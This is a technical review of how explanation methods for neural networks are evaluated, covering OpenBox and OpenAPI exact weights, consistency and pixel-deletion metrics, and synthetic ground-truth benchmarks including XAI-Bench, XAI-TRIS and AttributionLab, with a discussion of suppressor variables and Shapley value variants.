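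where $N(x)$ is a set of data points near $x$. In the two-unit network of the previous section, the exact weights at $(1,\,0.5)$ are $(1,-3)$ with a bias of 1. Applied to $(0.6,\,0.3)$, across a border, they predict a score of 0.7, while the network returns 0.6. Infidelity is zero at both points, but generalized infidelity registers the error of 0.1.

### Recovering weights from outputs

OpenAPI uses only a model's outputs, so it could fail to find the right weights. Cong and colleagues tested for this on all ten classes of Fashion-MNIST and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, sampling 1,000 test images from each dataset. They trained two models on each dataset. One was a ReLU network with layers of 784, 256, 128, 100 and 10 units, which reached 86.5% test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 97.1% on MNIST. The other was a logistic model tree, which uses yes-no questions about single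 pixels to send each image to a leaf, where a separate logistic regression classifies it. Each leaf is one linear region. The tree reached 87.0% test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 94.9% on MNIST.

The rival methods in this test also worked from outputs alone:

- The naive method solves OpenAPI's equations without the extra point that checks them.
- ZOO, originally a tool for attacking classifiers, estimates each slope from two points on either side of the image.
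- Two adapted versions of LIME fit the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities. One uses ordinary linear regression, and the other uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

All of them need a fixed perturbation distance $h$. Cong and colleagues tried $10^{-2}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-8}$, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

Two of the metrics score the sampled points. Region difference is 0 for an image if all the points lie in its linear region and 1 if any of them does not. Weight difference measures how far the true weights at the sampled points differ from those at the image:

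$$\mathrm{WD}=\frac{1}{(C-1)\,m}\sum_{c'\neq c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|D^{0}_{c,c'}-D^{i}_{c,c'}\big\|_1 .$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $m$ is the number of sampled points, and $D^{0}_{c,c'}$ and $D^{i}_{c,c'}$ are the differences between the weights of classes $c$ and $c'$ at the image and at point $i$. The notation $\|\cdot\|_1$ means the sum of absolute values. A third metric scores the explanation itself, as the distance between the true decision features $D_c$ and the recovered ones $D_c^*$:

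$$\mathrm{L1Dist}=\|D_c-D_c^*\|_1 .$$

On every model and dataset, OpenAPI had an average region difference and weight difference of 0 and the best L1 distance. On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST respectively, it needed an average of 6.0 and 8.6 rounds for the tree and 10.3 and 10.8 for the network, and it never needed as many as 20. Each round takes 785 new queries, so explaining one prediction of the network took more than 8,000 queries on average. Ten rounds also mean nine halvings, which leave the final box about 1/500 of its original width. The network's linear regions are evidently tiny, at least for changes that affect every pixel at once.

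No fixed distance did as well. At $h=10^{-4}$, ZOO's points always stayed in the right region for the tree, but they left the right region for 0.5% of images with the Fashion-MNIST network and 1% with the MNIST network. Smaller distances kept the points inside, but rounding errors eventually increased the L1 distance again. Ridge regression did badly on every dataset. When the sampled outputs hardly vary, fitting them reduces the error by less than it increases the penalty on the coefficients, so the fitted model shrinks to a constant. The penalty caused this failure, not LIME's general approach, and the version with ordinary regression did much better. Given enough points inside one region, ordinary regression on log-ratios solves the same equations as OpenAPI.

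The zeros for region difference and weight difference follow from OpenAPI's stopping rule, which accepts a sample only when all its equations agree. L1 distance is a harder test, but it needs true weights to compare with. Cong and colleagues took the network's true weights from OpenBox, a method several of them had devised, and read the tree's directly from the leaf.

The apparent circularity of using OpenBox as the reference does little harm. OpenBox starts from the internal weights and OpenAPI from the outputs, so a mistake in one program would normally show up as a disagreement, and the tree gives the same result without OpenBox. The more serious limit is that both references assume $D_c$, the unweighted average over all rival classes, is the right quantity to report. The experiment, which used one trained network and one tree per dataset, shows that OpenAPI recovers this quantity in practice.

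### Explanations of neighbouring images

Both papers measure consistency across inputs. They find an image's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance and compute the cosine similarity between the two explanations $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$:

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\gamma\cdot\gamma'}{\|\gamma\|_2\,\|\gamma'\|_2}.$$

A similarity of 1 means the two explanations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. OpenBox's similarity was 1 for about half of the images, and LIME's similarities were much lower. OpenAPI also beat all of its rivals, LIME and three methods with access to the model's parameters, on both models and both datasets. The three methods were Saliency Maps (which reports the absolute value of the gradient), gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients.

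A similarity of exactly 1 mostly indicates that the two images share a linear region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that, except for coincidental parameter values, different regions have different gradients if at least one unit is on in every layer. The score therefore depends on the size of the regions relative to the distance between images, and larger networks have smaller regions. In the experiments of *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the number of regions along a straight line was close to the number of hidden units at the start of training, then fell slightly before recovering. According to *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023), the expected distance to the nearest region border is inversely proportional to the number of units. The Fashion-MNIST networks of Chu and colleagues had ten hidden units,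 and the network of Cong and colleagues had 484.

The score could be much lower on a credit dataset, even with the same method. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) computed the same closed-form weights for a network with four hidden layers of 40 units, trained on 80% of 9,871 credit records. Those roughly 7,900 training records fell into 7,423 regions, so almost every applicant had a separate linear model, and neighbours would rarely have a similarity of exactly 1. Nearly every pair would score 1 with the constrained network for boots and bags, where one region holds 99.8% of the training images. Sudjianto and colleagues also warn that the weights may be unreliable in regions with only a few records, and they merge such regions with their neighbours. The merged model is easier to read but no longer matches the original network exactly.

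A program that returned the same heatmap for every image would get a perfect similarity score without using the network at all. Exact weights can score 0 even though they are correct. This happens in the two-feature minimum network at the border where the weights switch from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$.

The comparisons with other methods also have problems. Part of the difference between LIME's explanations of two neighbours is sampling noise. Saliency Maps scored worse partly because Cong and colleagues took the gradient of the prediction after the softmax. The gradient of the class score before the softmax would also have scored 1 for every pair of images in the same region.

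Integrated Gradients was the most consistent of the three gradient methods. Cong and colleagues attribute this to its averaging over many points, which they say also makes its explanations less accurate. A method can therefore gain consistency by describing the network less exactly. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in larger image classifiers. ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, which makes their plain gradients noisy. Methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother heatmaps by in effect explaining a smoother substitute for the network, which makes the explanations less faithful to the network itself.

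### Changing the highest-ranked pixels

Both papers also altered the pixels that an explanation ranked highest and recorded the effect on the prediction. If $\tilde x$ is the altered image and $p_c$ the probability of class $c$, the change of prediction probability is

$$\mathrm{CPP}=|p_c(x)-p_c(\tilde x)|.$$

The number of label-changed instances, NLCI, counts the images whose predicted class changes. Higher values of both are supposed to indicate a better explanation.

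Chu and colleagues tested the constrained networks by setting a few top-weighted pixels to zero. OpenBox beat LIME on both measures throughout, and by more on boots and bags. Chu's team explain that most probabilities for those images were almost exactly 0 or 1, which left LIME little variation to fit. In these networks, nearly all the images lie in one region, which makes the networks a favourable case for local weights.

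Cong and colleagues ranked the pixels by absolute weight and changed up to 200 of the 784, one after another. To lower the probability, they set a pixel to 0 if its weight was positive and to 1 if it was negative. OpenAPI did best most of the time, gradient times input did better than Integrated Gradients, and LIME did worse than most of the gradient methods. Saliency Maps came last. It reports only absolute values, so the rule sets every selected pixel to 0, even where a brighter pixel would have lowered the probability. Its last place shows that an unsigned heatmap is a poor guide to which way to change a pixel, but is only weak evidence about the gradient used to make the heatmap.

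Ranking pixels by weight is also wrong for this test, even for a linear model, because blackening a pixel with value $x_i$ and positive weight $w_i$ lowers the score by $w_ix_i$. Blackening a pixel with value 0.1 and weight 3 lowers the score by 0.3, while blackening one with value 0.9 and weight 2 lowers it by 1.8. If a pixel is already black, blackening it changes nothing. An exact explanation can therefore do worse on this test than a less exact one that ranks pixels by their contribution.

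A bigger problem is that this test moves pixels all the way to 0 or 1, while the boxes in which OpenAPI found constant weights were tiny. After a few such changes the image has probably left the region where the weights hold, and after 200 it may be off-distribution. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023) reports that deleting half the pixels of a photograph moved it a distance of 57,994, compared with less than 250 for tests that stay close to the original. The paper calls such distant images debatable evidence about a model's local behaviour. No theorem guaranteed that OpenBox and OpenAPI would win on CPP. Their success is an empirical finding that the exact weights of these particular models remained useful far outside the regions where they hold.

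The finding did not carry over to a larger network. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, fine-tuned VGG-16, a convolutional ReLU network, on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. They compared seven methods on two tests, insertion and deletion, which add or remove pixels in order of importance and measure the area under the performance curve. A good explanation scores high on insertion and low on deletion. Saliency, which they equate with the exact local weights, had the worst insertion score, 0.822. Its deletion score was 0.255, compared with 0.168 for the best method. Multiplying the weights by the pixel values improved the scores to 0.883 and 0.215, as one would expect if contributions suit these tests better than weights. Integrated Gradients scored better still, at 0.926 and 0.176.

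Lim and colleagues also object that exact weights are inconsistent, but in a different sense. In their example, one route through the hidden units supports the positive class for an input and another supports the negative class, and the exact weights add the two together. Their method keeps only selected routes. It had the best insertion score, 0.936, but describes only part of the network's computation.

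### Later repeats and what they would need to change

The closest repeat is in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* by Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026). They computed the same matrix and bias for small networks on five tabular datasets and for convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and reproduced individual predictions without error. This confirms the algebra on new data, although the agreement was again certain in advance. OpenBox does not try to list every region, so it is not subject to Barua and colleagues' objection that exponential growth in the number of regions makes it impractical for all but very small networks.

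Variants of the other metrics are still in use. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) removes highly ranked features step by step and adds up the drops in the predicted class's probability, much as CPP does. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare neighbours by the average absolute difference between their coefficients. Unlike cosine similarity, this measure also captures differences in size between explanations that point in the same direction.

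Someone repeating the experiments now would first have to choose different networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluates six image classifiers, and only ResNet101 is piecewise linear. Four use the smooth activations GELU or SiLU, and MobileNetV4 mixes ReLU stages with smooth ones. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) shows that the closed form extends to convolutional and graph networks, so exact weights can be computed for ResNet101. The smooth networks have no linear regions to recover, so a test on them would need another exactly defined target, such as Shapley values.

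A repeat should also report how far each explanation holds. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove that if the model could be any differentiable function, knowing its exact gradient at one input does not restrict its predictions on other data. The gradient becomes informative once there are limits on how steep and how curved the function can be. For a piecewise linear network, the region's boundaries supply some of the missing information. If hidden unit $i$ receives the input $z_i(x)$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest border is

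$$\min_i\ \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\|\nabla z_i(x)\|_2}.$$

In the two-unit network at the input $(1,\,0.5)$, both units receive 0.5 and both gradients have length $\sqrt2$, so the weights $(1,-3)$ hold for any change to the input shorter than about 0.35.

With the regions known, the consistency test can measure the share of neighbours that lie in the same region, then the similarity of the remaining pairs, which the method does not fix in advance. Training several networks from different random seeds would show how much both figures vary. LIME needs repeated runs on each image to separate its sampling noise from real differences between neighbours. The pixel test needs to change pixels in order of the predicted change in the score, use small changes as well as large ones, and include a random order as a control. A repeat of the OpenAPI test would have to state a numerical tolerance, because rounding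 keeps 786 equations from agreeing perfectly even when every point lies in the same region.

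## How can data be made so that the right explanation is known?

The tests of OpenBox and OpenAPI took their reference weights from the model itself, which works only for models made of linear pieces. To test explanations of other networks, researchers can start from the data instead. They invent a rule that produces the labels, train a network on the labelled data, and check whether an explanation of the network identifies the features in the rule, which serve as a data ground truth. This method works with any network and any attribution method, as long as the network has learned the intended rule.

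### Tables with a known rule

The simplest designs use tables of numbers. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library that draws features from a known distribution and computes a label from them. In its linear datasets, the label is $w\cdot x$, with weights $0,1,2,\dots,d-1$ for $d$ features, so the first feature does not affect the label and the last one matters most. In the piecewise linear datasets, the weights apply in this order when the features add up to a positive number and in reverse order otherwise, so the right explanation depends on the input. Other datasets pass each feature through a step function or a curve before adding up the results.

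Users of the library can also set a correlation $\rho$ between every pair of features. With three features and $\rho=0.5$, the feature with weight 0 has a correlation of 0.57 with the label, even though it has no influence on the label. A network could rely on this feature to some extent and still predict fairly well, so the weights in the rule don't reliably show how a trained network uses the features.

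Liu and colleagues score explanations against the trained network's Shapley values instead. For absent features, XAI-Bench averages the network's output over the values that they are likely to take given the known ones. In a real dataset, few rows or none match a given combination of known values, so an estimate of this average may be poor. For Gaussian features there is an exact formula. Let $A$ be the absent features and $B$ the known ones, with values $x_B$. Then $A$ is again Gaussian, with mean and covariance

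$$\mu_{A|B}=\mu_A+\Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}(x_B-\mu_B),\qquad \Sigma_{A|B}=\Sigma_{AA}-\Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}\Sigma_{BA},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of the original distribution. One can draw samples from this distribution, run the network on them and average the outputs. The only error left is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows.

The library's GT-Shapley metric is the correlation between an attribution and these reference values, so a perfect score is 1. Liu and colleagues tested a network trained on curved terms with $\rho=0.5$. SHAPR, a SHAP variant that models dependence between features, scored 0.93, SHAP 0.81, LIME 0.71 and random numbers 0.00. The breakDown method scored −0.13, although it came first on monotonicity, another of the library's metrics.

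XAI-Bench can also imitate real data. Liu and colleagues took a table of wines with 11 measured properties and a quality rating, drew Gaussian features with the same covariances, and labelled each artificial wine according to the most similar real ones. For a decision tree trained on these data, SHAPR scored 0.945, SHAP 0.825 and LIME 0.745. This more realistic labelling rule has no weights to read off, so the computed Shapley values are the only reference answer left.

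### More than one exact Shapley value

Even when the distribution is fully known, "the exact Shapley value" can mean different things. Suppose a network computes $f=x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, both features are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the input is $(1,1)$. When only $x_2$ is known, the conditional version of the Shapley value uses the mean of $x_1$ given $x_2=1$, which is 0.8 by the formula above. The interventional version treats the features as independent, so it holds $x_2$ at 1 and draws $x_1$ from its overall distribution, which has a mean of 0.

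| Features present | Average output, conditional | Average output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional value of $x_2$ is the average of what it adds when it comes first, 0.8, and what it adds when it comes second, 0. The conditional Shapley values are therefore $(0.6,\,0.4)$, and the interventional ones are $(1,\,0)$.

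So the conditional version gives 40% of the credit to a feature that the network never uses. Liu and colleagues consider this acceptable if the aim is to be "true to the data", for example when studying how a drug response depends on RNA measurements. They recommend the interventional version, which is "true to the model", for explaining why a model denied a loan.

A different weakness of the interventional version is that it uses combinations of features that are very rare in the data. In the example, about one sample in 15 combines $x_2=1$ with a value of $x_1$ below −1.5, but a gap that wide between the two features is a four-standard-deviation event in the data. A network that saw no such cases in training may give odd outputs for them, and those outputs then affect the Shapley values.

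The choice of version also affects the benchmark's results. SHAP assumes that features are independent, so it estimates the interventional values. Some of the difference between its 0.81 and SHAPR's 0.93 is probably due to SHAP estimating a different version, not to poor approximation.

### Scenes and shapes

Pictures need a different kind of rule, since nobody can assign a sensible weight to each pixel. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used questions to pick out the relevant pixels. They built on CLEVR, an existing collection of computer-rendered scenes. Each scene in their set contains 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface, in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Every question comes with a small program that works out the answer from a list of the objects. For "What colour is the large metal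 sphere?", the program filters the list by size, material and shape until one object remains, and that object's pixels are the reference explanation.

CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 scenes. Its 39,761 simple questions have one target object each, while its 100,000 complex questions can involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations, so several objects may be relevant. Different questions about one scene have different reference explanations, so a program that outlined every object without using the network could not do well, though it might on ordinary photographs with one large object in the middle. Arras and colleagues leave the images unaltered, which avoids the off-distribution inputs that deletion tests produce. They compared ten attribution methods on a Relation Network, a type of network that did very well on CLEVR, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons.

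The grey surface carries no information about the answer, but the other objects may. To find the large metal sphere, a network has to distinguish it from the small one next to it, and its training doesn't prevent it from using the small sphere's pixels to do so. An attribution that assigns some relevance to the small sphere scores lower, even if it describes the network correctly.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler objects and busier backgrounds. Its six classes are circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty. Each shape has a random colour, size, rotation and position, and is placed on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not occur in the training set. The shape's pixels are the reference answer. The paper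 uses these answers mainly to test evaluation metrics. One widely used metric, Average Drop, measures how much the network's confidence falls when it is given only the highlighted regions. Among the metrics compared, it had the lowest correlation with similarity to the reference answer.

Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that the shapes drive the classification, because all four of their networks reached about 99% test accuracy. This is convincing, since no classifier could do so well from backgrounds that are unrelated to the class. But a network may also use pixels outside the shape. To recognise an empty circle, it has to detect that the scene shows through the middle, and an outline is visible only by contrast with whatever lies beside it. Some of the credit that explanations give to the background may therefore be correct, though Domeniconi and colleagues count all of it as error.

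### When several features predict the label

Accuracy is much weaker evidence of which features a model uses when there is more than one way to predict the label. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives an example with three binary features and a hidden coin flip. On heads the label is $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, which is 1 if the two features differ and 0 if they are equal. On tails it is $x_1$ XOR $x_3$. A model that always computes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ is right 75% of the time, and so is a model that always computes $x_1$ XOR $x_3$. No model can do better without seeing the coin. All three features are in the rule, but a correct explanation of either model leaves one of them out. Even perfect accuracy would not show which features a network uses if two of them carry the same information.

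Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, created such a case by putting a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, then training networks to tell the two animals apart. On new pictures with the same proportions of watermarks, the networks had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning they ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92% of the time. When the watermark appeared on half the pictures of each class, the AUROC fell to 0.79. Networks trained on balanced pictures scored 0.89 on both test sets. The first networks had evidently relied on the watermark, which could not be detected from their high score on matching data alone.

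Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to identical test pictures. The watermarked area received about twice the average importance per pixel, whether the network had trained with an informative watermark, a balanced one or none. The difference between informative and balanced training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the test picture contained a watermark explained 61% to 70%. These heatmaps would therefore be almost useless for finding out which network had learned the shortcut.

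The methods may still be right about the networks, however. A network trained on balanced pictures may need to detect the watermark to cancel its effect on the animal underneath, and Clark and colleagues measured only the size of the attributions, not their sign. Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence against two of the methods, GradientSHAP and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. They stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks classified about as well as before, but these two methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Nothing visible had changed, so the two methods must respond strongly to the size of the stored numbers.

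### Suppressor variables

A feature that helps to cancel noise, as the watermark may have done, can be useful without being related to the label at all. Let $s$ be a signal and $n$ some noise, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$y=s,\qquad x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

$x_2$ is useless for predicting $y$ on its own, but subtracting it from $x_1$ gives $y$ exactly, while the best prediction from $x_1$ alone, $x_1/2$, has a mean squared error of 1/2. This makes $x_2$ a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

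In the latest version of their paper, from April 2026, Haufe and colleagues argue that attributions should not mark $x_2$ as important if people are to use them for checking models, making discoveries or choosing interventions. They propose a condition called the statistical association property:

$$e_j\neq 0\ \Rightarrow\ x_j\not\perp y.$$

A feature may receive a non-zero score $e_j$ only if it is statistically related to the label. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all violate this condition. A doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that age and the disease are linked. Similarly, a high score for sex in a hiring model could mean either that the model uses sex to predict performance or that it removes the influence of sex from another feature.

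Haufe and colleagues also object to tests that delete features. Removing $x_2$ makes predictions worse, so a method scores better on these tests if it marks $x_2$. They therefore prefer synthetic data in which the designer knows which features are related to the label.

### XAI-TRIS and EXACT

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built image datasets on this principle. They hid tetrominoes, the four-block shapes known from the game Tetris, in pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Leaving out some smoothing and scaling, most of the pictures follow the rule

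$$x=\alpha\,a+(1-\alpha)\,\eta,$$

where $a$ is the pattern of tetrominoes, $\eta$ is the background and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the signal. There are four tasks with 40,000 pictures per dataset.

| Task | What determines the label |
|---|---|
| LIN | a T at the top left or an L at the bottom right |
| MULT | the same shapes, multiplied into the background instead of added |
| RIGID | a T or an L, at a random position and rotation |
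| XOR | whether the T and the L, both present, have the same sign or opposite signs |

Each task has three kinds of background: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and photographs from ImageNet. The smoothed noise creates suppressors because a pixel just outside a tetromino has almost the same noise as a pixel just inside it, so a network can subtract one from the other, as in $x_1-x_2$.

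The reference answer is the set of tetromino pixels. Each picture in LIN and MULT contains only one of the two shapes, but the reference answer includes the positions of both because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. A network could solve these tasks by looking at one corner. Clark and colleagues accept an explanation showing only that corner as equally correct, so two of their three scores penalize explanations lightly for omitting tetromino pixels and heavily for highlighting the background.

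Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and compared them with simple image filters that ignore the model. In most cases, scores were worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. On the RIGID and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, nearly every method did worse than a Laplace filter, which only detects edges. The networks classified at least 99.5% of these pictures correctly, so classification errors cannot explain the poor scores. Clark and colleagues urge some caution about RIGID because the shapes had to stand out strongly for the networks to learn the task, which favours an edge detector. Explanations also differed greatly between types of network with similar accuracy.

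It is less clear that the attribution methods caused the low scores. On the LIN task, logistic regression reached 90% accuracy with independent noise at $\alpha=0.03$, and 100% with smoothed noise at the weaker signal $\alpha=0.02$. Averaging over the pixels of a shape removes independent noise, but not noise that neighbouring pixels share. With smoothed noise, the model therefore probably subtracted the surroundings from the shape to cancel the shared noise, and an attribution that marks the surroundings may correctly describe the model. XAI-TRIS gives such an attribution a low score whether or not it is correct. Checking whether it is correct requires knowing independently what the network does, for example by setting its weights by hand or by intervening on single features.

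*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype web platform for running such tests. A researcher downloads the training data and a trained network, then uploads the code of an explanation method. The platform runs the code on held-back pictures, scores the results and publishes them on a leaderboard. It supplies the networks because a network's accuracy affects the scores of its explanations, as the paper notes, citing Arras and colleagues. The first tests used XAI-TRIS. The plans also included brain scans of healthy adults with artificial lesions added, where the task is to tell regular from irregular lesions.

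The EXACT paper says that the network should ideally learn only the patterns in the reference answer, so that the scores are fair. It adds that trained networks also use suppressors in practice, but it infers this from the networks' explanations, which is circular in a test of explanation methods. However, the accuracy figures for LIN support the same conclusion.

### The case for reporting suppressors

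Other researchers define importance in a way that includes $x_2$. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) quotes an earlier definition of importance as the predictive power a feature gives the model. It proposes a minimal requirement that a feature count as important only if the model performs worse without it. In the example, $x_2$ meets this requirement because leaving it out raises the error from 0 to 1/2. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes the usual practice for models that sum one term per feature, which is to measure a feature's importance by the variance of its term. For $x_1-x_2$, this gives 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

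There is also a practical argument for treating $x_2$ as important. If $x_2$ comes from a sensor that breaks and returns 0, the model outputs $s+n$ instead of $s$. An engineer who had read that $x_2$ was unimportant would look for the fault in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" $x_2$, since its output, $s$, is statistically independent of $x_2$. They also point out that intervening on $x_2$ would leave the output unchanged. This is true if the intervention changes the noise itself, because $x_1$ then changes by the same amount. But changing only the model's input $x_2$ changes the output one for one. An explanation of the model's function has to reflect the effect of changing that input alone, whereas an explanation of the process that generated the data has to reflect the effect of changing the noise.

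Haufe and colleagues agree that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and that most attribution methods aim to identify these features. But they maintain that a list of these features does not explain why the model uses them.

No attribution can always satisfy both the statistical association property and sensitivity, one of the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for a feature if it is the only difference between the input and the baseline and the outputs differ. With the baseline $(3,0)$ and the input $(3,1)$, only $x_2$ changes, and the output of $x_1-x_2$ drops from 3 to 2. Sensitivity therefore requires a non-zero score for $x_2$, but the statistical association property requires a score of zero.

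### Methods that leave suppressors out

Some methods are designed for people who want to know about the data. The Pattern approach, which Haufe and colleagues introduced in 2014, relates a linear model's output to one feature at a time. In the example, the covariance of $x_1-x_2$ is 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$, so only $x_1$ receives credit. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to single predictions of non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, starts from a local linear model such as LIME's.

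Looking at one feature at a time creates a new problem with XOR. If $y=x_1$ XOR $x_2$ and both features are fair coin flips, neither is related to $y$ on its own, although together they determine it. Under the statistical association property, applied to each feature separately, an explanation could not mark either as important. The same is true of the XOR task in XAI-TRIS, where each tetromino pixel is equally likely to be bright in both classes. Clark and colleagues still count these pixels as important because they also accept features that the designer has linked to the label. This is sensible, but statistics alone then cannot distinguish an XOR feature from a suppressor, since both are uninformative alone and informative in combination with other features.

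*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) distinguishes the XOR example from the suppressor example by cause and effect. In the XOR example the features cause the label, while in the suppressor example the label and the noise both cause $x_1$. The paper uses the product of two 0/1 variables as its own example of features that matter only jointly. XOR is a correct example of this, but the product is not, because it is more likely to be 1 whenever either factor is 1.

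Their method changes how the Shapley formula treats the other features. When it measures what feature $i$ adds to a set $S$, it does not condition on the observed values of $S$ but imagines that someone has forced the features in $S$ to take those values:

$$\mathbb E[y\mid x_i,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb E[y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)].$$

Forcing a feature to a value removes the influence of its usual causes. At the input $(3,1)$, where the signal is 2 and the noise is 1, observing $x_1=3$ makes $x_2$ informative about the signal. If $x_1$ is instead forced to be 3, $x_2$ gives no information about the signal, so its contribution is zero. The three versions of the Shapley value give the following results for the suppressor example.

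| Version | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, for the model $x_1-x_2$ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| cc-Shapley | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |

The interventional and conditional versions differ even in the sign they give $x_2$. The cc-Shapley values need not add up to the model's output, which Martin and Haufe accept as a consequence of treating the feature under study differently from the rest. In their simulated diabetes test, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose measurement. Under ordinary Shapley values, eating more carbohydrates appears to make diabetes less likely, because a large breakfast can also explain high glucose. The cc-Shapley value of the carbohydrates is zero.

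Computing cc-Shapley values requires knowing which variables cause which, and fitting two models for every feature and every set of other features. Each variable must also have the same meaning throughout the dataset. Because a pixel may show a tetromino in one picture and background in the next, cc-Shapley cannot supply reference answers for the image benchmarks. In the form that Martin and Haufe recommend, it also describes the best possible predictor rather than a particular trained network, which may not have learned to subtract $x_2$.

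## How can the network's own reasoning be made known?

A designer who knows the rule behind the labels still doesn't know what a network trained on them has learned. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a dataset of two pictures. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other has a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. A trained network classified both pictures correctly, and still did so when it saw only the objects at the edge. When it saw only the central objects, it did no better than guessing. The network had ignored the central objects, even though they are also part of the data ground truth.

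Testing an explanation of a network requires knowing how the network itself reaches its output, which is called the model ground truth. Researchers have obtained it by setting the weights themselves, by removing parts of the input that were often missing during training, or by training the network to respond to a known trigger.

### Setting the weights by hand

The main network in AttributionLab counts coloured pixels. Each picture has four patches on a nearly black background, whose value is 20 in all three colour channels on a scale from 0 to 255. About half the pixels in a patch have the patch's colour and the rest match the background. The class is the colour with the most pixels. Zhang and colleagues built the network from units that recognise a whole number $N$:

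$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big),\qquad I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}$ returns 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N$ returns 1 only if $x=N$. Three of these units make a detector for the colour $(R,G,B)$,

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big),$$

which returns 1 only if all three channels match. Later layers add up the detections for each colour, and the softmax turns the counts into probabilities. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

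Adding a pixel of any patch colour raises that colour's count by one, so every coloured pixel matters equally. The reference answer is 1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of a rival colour and 0 for the background. Trained networks often behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data. Zhang and colleagues imitated this with extra channels that are activated by any colour outside the design and have random connections to the counting layers.

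Each attribution's $F_1$ score combines precision (how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels) with recall (how fully it covers them), and a method fails if it scores below 0.5. A failure refutes the claim that the method is faithful for every network of this kind, but a method that passes may still fail on another network.

DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed only when the test ignored signs. LIME's result depended on the method used to segment the image. It failed with Felzenszwalb and scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with Quickshift, both common algorithms, and it exceeded 0.6 with SAM, a trained segmentation model.

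Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background colour. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method needs the correct baseline. However, this network reacts erratically to black, so changing a background pixel from black to its actual colour affects the output. An exact attribution relative to black should therefore give that pixel a score, but that score is an error according to the reference answer. The failure shows that the baseline and the reference answer don't match, not that the method computed its target badly.

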